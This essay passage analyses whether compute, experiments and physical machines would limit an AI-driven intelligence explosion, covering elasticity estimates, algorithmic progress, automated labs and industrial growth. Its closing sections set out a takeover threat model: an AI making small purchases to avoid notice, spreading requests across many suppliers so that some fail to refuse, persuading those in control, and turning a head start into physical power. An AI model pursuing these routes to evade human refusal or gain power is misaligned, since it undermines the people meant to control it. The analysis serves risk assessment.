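Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L eventually grows in proportion to A. Dividing the first equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithm quality, θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. Progress accelerates without limit only if this rate keeps rising as A rises, which requires:

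- φ > 1 if σ is below 1, because F stops growing
- φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 if σ = 1
- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1, because F grows in proportion to A

This example uses invented values, φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8. If σ is above 1, making algorithms ten times better eventually doubles the growth rate, since 10^0.3 is about 2. If σ is below 1 and effort has reached its ceiling, the same improvement cuts the growth rate by about two-thirds.

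Whitfill and Wu think φ > 1 is fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. So in their model a software-only explosion depends largely on whether σ is above or below 1.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula for F implies

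ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of compute. When staff become more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory should buy more compute per person, and σ measures how much more.

The dataset had 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. Some pay figures came from company accounts, and the rest from sources such as job advertisements and Glassdoor. The estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1, which suggests that more thinking can make up for a lack of compute.

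But larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of frontier experiments that a laboratory can afford:

E = x · K_research / K_training

The factor x accounts for extrapolation from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. Suppose x is 1 and a laboratory has 300 units of research compute and a largest model that takes 100 units to train. It can run three frontier experiments. If research compute and model size both grow tenfold, it has 3,000 units and each frontier experiment takes 1,000, so it can still run only three. But it can run ten times as many experiments as before at any fixed size.

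Using E instead of K adds training compute to the equation:

ln(K_research/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln K_training + constant

This time the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. At zero, extra researchers are useless unless the number of frontier experiments grows with them.

The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to staff, while a frontier experiment became more expensive. The laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If research depends on the amount of compute, they were buying more of an input that had become cheaper, as we would expect if compute can replace staff. If research depends on frontier experiments, they were spending a growing share on an input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

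### A ratio that never changes

Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data. They acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

Some algebra shows how much depends on the assumption. If K_research is always a third of K_training, then

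ln(K_research/H) = ln K_training − ln 3 − ln H

Training compute now appears on both sides of the second equation. In an ordinary regression, including it on the left changes only its own coefficient on the right. The estimate of σ therefore depends on whether, for a given size of training run, laboratories employed fewer people when staff were relatively expensive. They employed very slightly more, which gives an estimate of −0.10.

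So the assumption doesn't force σ to be close to zero, because a different staffing pattern would have produced a different estimate. But the estimate is supposed to measure how laboratories behave when they can afford more or fewer frontier experiments, and it contains no information about that.

The assumption also weakens an argument for the second version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should leave σ unchanged, but σ changes a great deal. With training compute on both sides of the equation, however, errors in the data alone could cause such a change.

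One third is probably the wrong ratio too. It probably comes from reports, described by Epoch AI, that OpenAI's 2024 costs included $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". But the $3 billion may include many experiments. If only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went on final runs, as Denain and Wu estimate, the ratio of experiments to final runs was about nine.

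If the true ratio had always been nine, only the constant would change, and both estimates of σ would stay the same. If the ratio had instead risen by 0.5% whenever staff became 1% more expensive relative to compute, whatever the size of the training runs, both estimates would be 0.5 higher, at about 3.1 and 0.4. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how the ratio changed.

The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the data. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. In principle 0.89 means a bottleneck, but with equal weights, effort could still grow more than 300-fold before levelling off. Whether σ is slightly above or below 1 therefore makes little difference for a long time.

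### Have small experiments been enough so far?

Tom Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages. He starts from estimates of σ in the rest of the economy, such as one of 0.7 for American manufacturing. With equal weights, that value means that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress only about sixfold. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop failures early and make every part of the software more efficient. He puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, which allows a speed-up of at least 32-fold.

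He also argues that factory data are a poor guide. They show the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster. And most of the data come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of many thousands.

Davidson's main argument about frontier experiments is historical. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier experiments those chips could run has fallen over the past ten years. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). At those rates, the number of possible frontier experiments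 falls by about a third each year. Davidson argues that if frontier experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it hasn't.

However, the number of researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold each year between 2022 and 2024. Even if research needed both researchers and experiments, more researchers could have made up for scarcer experiments for a while. The leading laboratories may also have got a growing share of the world's chips, which would have made the shortage less severe for them.

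A reader commenting on Davidson's post pointed out that the formula for F treats compute and labour alike, so a low σ also limits what extra compute can achieve. If today's AI companies had all their employees but only one person with an abacus to do the computing, the formula with σ around 0.7 would imply that modern chips could make their research only a few times faster, which is absurd. The limit depends on how scarce each input is at the start, and Davidson's figures assume that compute and labour start out equally important.

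The reader adds that compute for experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, and the number of researchers by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If σ were low, this imbalance should have left laboratories severely short of researchers, and AI systems doing research could then speed up progress greatly before compute became the limit.

Davidson himself accepts that a bottleneck is possible. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

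### What carries over from small models

Davidson's historical argument is much weaker if progress in algorithms itself depended on larger training runs. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this improvement came from.

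They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

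Much of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 1/29 to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it would need 1/352. A better rule for balancing model size against training data cut compute by a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain.

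Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved about as much on larger models as on smaller ones, so these improvements carry over from small experiments. But most of the total gain came from two changes whose value is easy to underestimate on a small model. The researchers warn that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing an idea at several small scales. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at the smallest scale, and that factor grows by 50% with each tenfold increase in scale. A researcher who tests only the smallest scale will miss this growth, but one who also tests a model trained with 100 times as much compute will measure a factor of 4.5, and can predict a factor of about 23 at a million times the original scale. The prediction is sensitive to the growth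 rate, though. If the factor grows by 40% per step instead, it will reach only about 15, and if it grows by 60%, about 34.

The rule for balancing model size and data is one such prediction that went wrong. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI extrapolated from fairly small models and recommended too little data for large ones. A DeepMind team corrected the rule in 2022. Later studies traced the mistake partly to technical choices that mattered more in small models, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. A careful researcher might have found these errors without a frontier experiment, but the field's best extrapolation was wrong for two years.

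Gundlach and colleagues' figures are themselves extrapolated from small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. They studied methods only up to 2023, and they found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason why the gains might have depended on scale. Laboratories were building large models, so they may have found methods that suit large models. They had little reason to look for an algorithm that gets the most out of a fixed amount of compute. An AI that could not get more chips would have a strong reason to look for one, as university laboratories already do.

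### Choosing better experiments

Better researchers can also learn more from the same compute by choosing their experiments well. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding program runs it, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. It can use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work on the same problems and used the best human attempt on each as the standard.

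Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score with about 43% of the compute. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

The scores at the end of each attempt show no such acceleration. One possible reason is that extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains late in an attempt. A model that scores slightly higher can then save a great deal of compute, because the lower-scoring researcher would have needed many more experiments to catch up.

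TasteVal is good evidence that thinking can replace compute in small experiments. Its compute budget is worth only about $100, at $2 to $3 an hour, so it can't show whether the results hold at the frontier. A better researcher would also need fewer frontier experiments, but a laboratory that can afford only three can't cut many, especially if it needs one to check the final design.

The models also work on problems that Sherburn chose. Choosing a problem is a separate skill, and Anthropic notes that a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time.

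Spending more on AI agents that do research may also bring rapidly diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by the evaluation group METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors started more slowly, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, but kept finding improvements for longer. Because the model was small, a lack of frontier experiments can't explain why the agents stalled.

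### Recent estimates of an explosion

Papers from September and October 2026 give very different impressions of how close an intelligence explosion is, partly because they treat experiments differently.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each generation of AI would have to help develop the next for progress to accelerate without more compute or people. They measure AI ability in points on Epoch AI's index. By their calculation, with algorithms and research effort both growing about threefold a year, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported becoming about four times as productive with AI, while the company's models gained about 16 points. That is about 9% per point (1.09^16 is roughly 4), and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. But they expect the gain per point to increase,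 so it could still reach 15% soon.

They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and Wu and Whitfill are both among the paper's authors.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, see "mixed evidence" on whether compute would be a bottleneck. They calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, but only if no other bottleneck appears. They also warn that past data may exaggerate how much researchers achieve on their own, because compute was growing at the same time. Training time could also limit progress, since a large run can take three months or more. The ways they list to get around a shortage of compute include better extrapolation from small tests and research that needs no experiments.

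Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran a simulation many times with different plausible values for the unknown quantities. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli deliberately left compute for experiments out of the model and included only the compute that AI researchers need to think. The 49% figure therefore applies only if experiments are not a bottleneck, and the true chance would be lower if they might be one.

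The result depends most on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. If many past efficiency gains needed larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, progress with fixed compute could be closer to the slow end.

AI systems that do research also need chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would have little reason to do this if it expected experiments to be its only bottleneck, but the starting share may have been tiny.

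Laboratories could get better evidence by giving some teams more researchers and others more compute, and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But in the table above, doubling the researchers increases effort by a factor of 1.3 if σ is 0.5 and 1.5 if σ is 2, a difference that few managers could judge reliably. With 100 times as many researchers, the factors are 2 and 30. AI workers could make a test on that scale affordable, with one team given 100 times as many of them as another and both given the same compute for experiments.

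## How far could an AI get with machines that already exist?

How far an AI could get with existing machines depends on its aim. In AI research, the main machines are chips, which anyone with money can rent. In most other fields, an AI would also need sequencers, factories, suppliers and people to do physical work.

An AI might aim to do something already possible on a much larger scale, such as sequencing a million genomes or building a million drones. Existing kinds of machines can do this work, and engineers already know how to do it and roughly what each unit costs, so the AI mainly needs enough machines and enough time.

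An AI might try to combine known techniques in new ways, as Bednorz and Müller did when they changed the recipe for a superconductor. Existing machines are enough for this when the idea can be tested with ordinary equipment. But nobody can know beforehand how many tests a new combination will take, or whether it will work.

Or an AI might look for something that no existing instrument can reveal, such as a particle too heavy for today's colliders to produce. It would then need a new machine, which existing ones can help to build.

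The high cost of frontier machines is a good reason to doubt that an AI could get far with the heavy particle, but it matters much less for the drones. Old machines are cheap, but an AI's progress with them would also depend on how long experiments take, how many machines are free, who owns them and who else can use them.

### Thinking instead of testing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with today's methods, thinks it could get what it needs from ordinary suppliers. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a sufficiently capable system, given "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", such as an internet connection, could build up abilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. It could buy from companies that sell to anyone and pay people to do the physical work.

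*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that an AI would still have to wait for some experiments. Similarly, if a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, not 18, because the hour of shopping takes as long as before. But the page argues that a good enough thinker can also shorten the experiments, for example by running many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable test.

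If a quick test is right 70% of the time and 25 such tests make independent errors, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But the errors are often not independent. If a drug works on cells in a dish but not in people, repeating the test in 25 dishes will give the same wrong answer.

The website also suggests preparing for several results at once. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row. Each takes six weeks and has two possible results, and the result determines which experiment comes next. Running them one at a time takes 60 weeks. An AI could cut this to 30 weeks by running each odd-numbered experiment together with both experiments that could follow it, for a total of 15 experiments. To finish in six weeks, it would have to start all 1,023 possible experiments at once.

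At $1,000 per experiment, the six-week version costs about $1 million instead of $10,000. Falling reproduction costs therefore let an AI spend more money to finish sooner. This doesn't work when an experiment needs something the previous one produces, such as a new chemical or an adult mouse.

Reasoning from existing observations may make a new experiment unnecessary. Before astronomers confirmed Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight in 1919, his theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. In 1911 Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending, but he corrected the figure by further thought before anyone measured it. This supports Yudkowsky's view, although astronomers had already spent many decades recording Mercury's orbit.

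Yudkowsky notes that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold has since predicted protein structures, but it needed the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures found by experiment. No such archive exists for kinds of machine that nobody has built. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on how well a superintelligence could predict the behaviour of those machines from general physics and chemistry, which nobody can yet measure.

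### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expects experiments to set a firmer limit. The AI he imagines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students.

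Amodei predicts that such an AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or changing living things. This fits Krauss's emphasis on new tools. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly and with little money, so Amodei thinks talent is scarcer than equipment. With enough talent, he expects at least ten such discoveries a year.

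One of his examples is CRISPR. Biologists had known about these odd stretches of bacterial DNA since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use the system to edit genes. Better thinking could surely have shortened the delay, but biologists also had to wait for data. They first had to discover that the stretches contained pieces of virus DNA, which they did in 2005 by comparing the stretches with sequences that laboratories had built up in the meantime.

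Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year. If the first took ten years, the average pace would be the same, but there would be more time for slow experiments. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and researchers have to redesign new equipment several times before it works. An AI could run many projects at once, but each would still take some minimum time.

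Others expect institutions to slow progress more than biology does. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress because of human failings and legal constraints. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that funding a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months. An AI with its own money could skip the grant application, but not the safety rules for a drug trial. Regulators can apply those rules more flexibly in an emergency. They approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

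Amodei expects AI to keep improving, but thinks the extra intelligence would matter less than people imagine, because other things would limit progress by then. He also expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to find them much faster. So they disagree mostly about how much extra intelligence helps a researcher who is already brilliant.

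### What is unlimited intelligence worth?

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a model for this question. He treats research as a large number of tasks, some for people and some for machines. If r is the output of a task, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

This is the same kind of formula as the one for research effort in AI, but with many tasks instead of two inputs. An elasticity of substitution σ corresponds to θ = 1 − 1/σ. Most of Jones's examples use θ = −1, or σ = 0.5. The formula is then a harmonic mean, so the weakest tasks affect the result most.

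Now let θ = −1, suppose that all tasks cost the same at first, and let AI make some of them free and unlimited. Call the remaining share f. Only the remaining tasks now hold back the harmonic mean, which makes progress 1/f times as fast. The laboratory can also move its whole budget to those tasks and do 1/f times as much of each. Together, these give

maximum speed-up = 1/f²

If AI automates half of the tasks, research can go at most 4 times as fast, however intelligent the AI is. If it automates 90%, the limit is 100 times as fast.

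When tasks differ in cost, f is the share of current spending that goes on work AI can't speed up. Jones's examples assume that a third of spending already goes on machines and that AI makes all of the machines' work free. Automating half of the human tasks as well then allows a speed-up of up to 9 times, and automating 90% of them allows up to 225 times. But if AI takes over only half of the machines' work and none of the people's, f is 5/6 and the limit is 1.44 times. Jones leaves telescopes and particle accelerators, among other machines, in the half that AI doesn't take over.

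His model can be adapted to frontier machines, though the adaptation here is not a result from his paper. Let f be the share of research that has to wait for frontier machines, and suppose AI makes everything else free. A laboratory can use the money it saves to hire more technicians within weeks, but it can't build another collider that quickly. While the amount of frontier machine time stays fixed, the second factor of 1/f disappears.

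| Share of research that waits for frontier machines | Maximum speed-up if money buys more machine time | Maximum speed-up if machine time is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The share of work that needs expensive instruments is close to zero in pure mathematics and large in particle physics. In biology it is probably small, although much of the work there has to wait for slow experiments on ordinary machines. In a field where the share is 10%, expensive instruments limit progress but still allow ten years of it in a year.

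The figures are very sensitive to θ. Jones bases his value on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1. They compared teams with different members, so their estimate measures how far a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. That may differ from how far thinking can make up for a lack of machines. A θ of −0.2 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, the low end of Davidson's range for AI research. At that θ, automating half of the tasks would allow a 64-fold speed-up instead of a fourfold one.

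Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like as much. This is good evidence that faster arithmetic alone doesn't transform a field, but weaker evidence about an AI that also chooses the questions, designs the studies and interprets the results. Jones agrees that automating more kinds of task matters more than doing a few of them extremely well.

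He adds that the economy as a whole also has bottlenecks, because slow industries hold back fast ones. This is a reason to doubt that AI would soon make economic growth ten times faster. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could gain power over its rivals, because that might require rapid progress in only one or two fields.

### What automated laboratories have done so far

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a laboratory run largely by robots. The companies wanted a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. The experiments used known ingredients and existing equipment. They covered only one protein, and people still had to prepare materials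 and oversee the robots.

If a million copies of an AI each designed one mixture an hour, together they would design 36,000 in about two minutes. An AI like the one Amodei imagines would produce far more ideas than laboratories could test, so much of its advantage would have to come from choosing well among them.

Better experimental design can also get more data from the same equipment. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described an automated chemistry laboratory that measures reactions continuously as the ingredients flow through a narrow tube. Earlier systems of this kind waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new one collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever AI to find gains like this repeatedly.

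An AI can also rely on people to carry out its experiments. In May 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had identified ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed the experiments and analysed the results, and human scientists did the laboratory work. The project took about two and a half months, but the evidence came from cells in dishes. Finding out whether the drug helps patients would take a clinical trial, and better analysis could not shorten that to weeks.

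In July 2026, Semafor published a forecast that AI models will run whole cycles of experiments day and night in fully automated laboratories. A laboratory that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 gets about four times as much use out of each machine. That helps with tasks that keep a machine busy, but it doesn't shorten an experiment that needs three weeks in an incubator.

### Waiting for a free machine

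A machine with a low price per use may still be busy. In the simplest model from queueing theory, jobs arrive at random and vary in length. If a machine is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average job length.

A two-day job waits 8 days on a machine that is busy 80% of the time, 18 days at 90% and 38 days at 95%. If an AI added an eighth to the first machine's workload, taking it from 80% to 90%, everyone's wait would more than double. Laboratories schedule their work, so their waits are shorter than these, but they still rise steeply as a machine approaches full use. Older 8-inch chip lines had little capacity to spare in 2026.

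An AI with enough money could pay to go ahead of other customers. They would then wait longer or pay more, which limits how much capacity the AI could take over before people noticed.

### The owner can refuse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the important limits lie outside the AI. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (2025), they argue that a long chain of events connects an AI's abilities to its effects on the world, and that people can intervene at many points along it. An AI can't remove those points by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though failing to replace it has an enormous cost.

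They also reject the idea that biology fixes what people can do. Human ability depends on tools, which now include AI, so the right comparison is between an AI and trained people who have AI tools. Kapoor also argued on a 2025 Carnegie Endowment podcast that even a capable system needs human and institutional choices before it has power in the real world.

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor question the common assumption that science will speed up greatly as researchers adopt AI at every stage of their work.

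The argument that people can refuse an AI access is strongest for frontier machines, because few people control them. Only one laboratory has a laser that can achieve ignition, and only three companies make leading-edge chips. Cheap machines have many owners. If an AI makes an improper request to 50 suppliers, and each independently has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is only about 8%. If suppliers reported such requests to each other, the first one to refuse could alert the rest, so sharing information would help much more than making each supplier slightly stricter.

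Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI "are (and should be) external to those systems". The "should be" is a recommendation, which owners may not follow. A company that gets results faster by letting an AI run its laboratory has a reason to drop human approvals. And if an AI works openly for a government or a large company, the owners of the machines may want it to succeed, in which case their control limits the AI only as much as they choose.

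### Using old machines to build more machines

So far this section has assumed a fixed number of machines. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could also expand physical capacity, in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots would replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year. Eventually, machines that build things atom by atom might copy themselves in days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses doubling times as short as a week and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

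*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure for robot factories by a different method, using the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. At present people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories now would be pointless because there would be nobody to work in them. If robots could do the work, the economy could put most of its output into more machines, and Binder calculates that it would then double roughly every year.

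He assumes no new science or change in production methods, but he does assume an AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, including controlling robots. He thinks current systems are not close to this. With such an AI, the robots look affordable. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but Binder still estimates it at well under two years. If some tasks prove impossible to automate, people freed from other work could do them. With one task in 20 left for humans, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. A shortage of minerals would not stop growth either. Cheap oil would run out, however, and doing without fossil fuels would raise the doubling time closer to two years.

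Growth would start more slowly because the world has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

If he is right, expensive frontier machines would also become easier to afford. After the economy doubled three times, a $19 billion collider would take up about the same share of it as a $2.4 billion one does now. Building the collider would still take time, even with plenty of robots.

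The last of Davidson and Hadshar's stages depends on technology that nobody has. An AI therefore could not achieve doubling in a week just by repeating known capabilities. It would first have to make a very difficult new combination work, or discover something new.

### How much is a head start worth?

The falling price of a sequencer or an old chip gives an AI no advantage over rivals who can buy the same machines, just as the performance effect helps every developer. To get ahead, the AI has to use the machines better, own more of them or start earlier.

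If two sides begin with equal industries that grow at the same rate, the leader's advantage in size is

2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

In December 2026, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the proprietary models was 93 days. A lead of that length would make the leader's industry about 1.2 times as large as its rival's if industry doubles every year, and about 10,000 times as large if it doubles every week. Whether a short lead in AI could become overwhelming physical power therefore depends greatly on whether very fast replication is possible.

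Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That is true once growth has reached that rate. On his own schedule for electricity, the leader would have quadrupled its supply after six years, while a rival two years behind would have doubled it, so the leader would have only twice as much. Starting size also matters, since a country with a quarter of its rival's industry would need the full two-year lead just to match it.

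A country can gain great military power without new science. The United States built about 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War, mostly established designs or improved versions of them. By contrast, most of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion went on plants of a kind nobody had built before, to produce nuclear material for the atomic bomb. Binder expects automated industry to give its owners military power through quantity, as with the aircraft. Their rivals could see the factories going up and try to build their own, form alliances or attack before the advantage became too large.

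An AI might also gain power without building much. It can test software in seconds on copies of the real thing, so physical machines delay very little of that work. Or it could influence the people who already control factories and armies. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. If they are wrong about persuasion, the ability of those in control to refuse an AI becomes a much weaker safeguard.

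An AI working in secret could not order a million drones or take over a large share of the world's foundries without someone asking why. It would have to make small purchases and combine existing machines in clever ways, which might not work the first time. An AI working openly for a government could use whole industries, but it would have to outpace rivals who knew what it was doing and had AI systems of their own.
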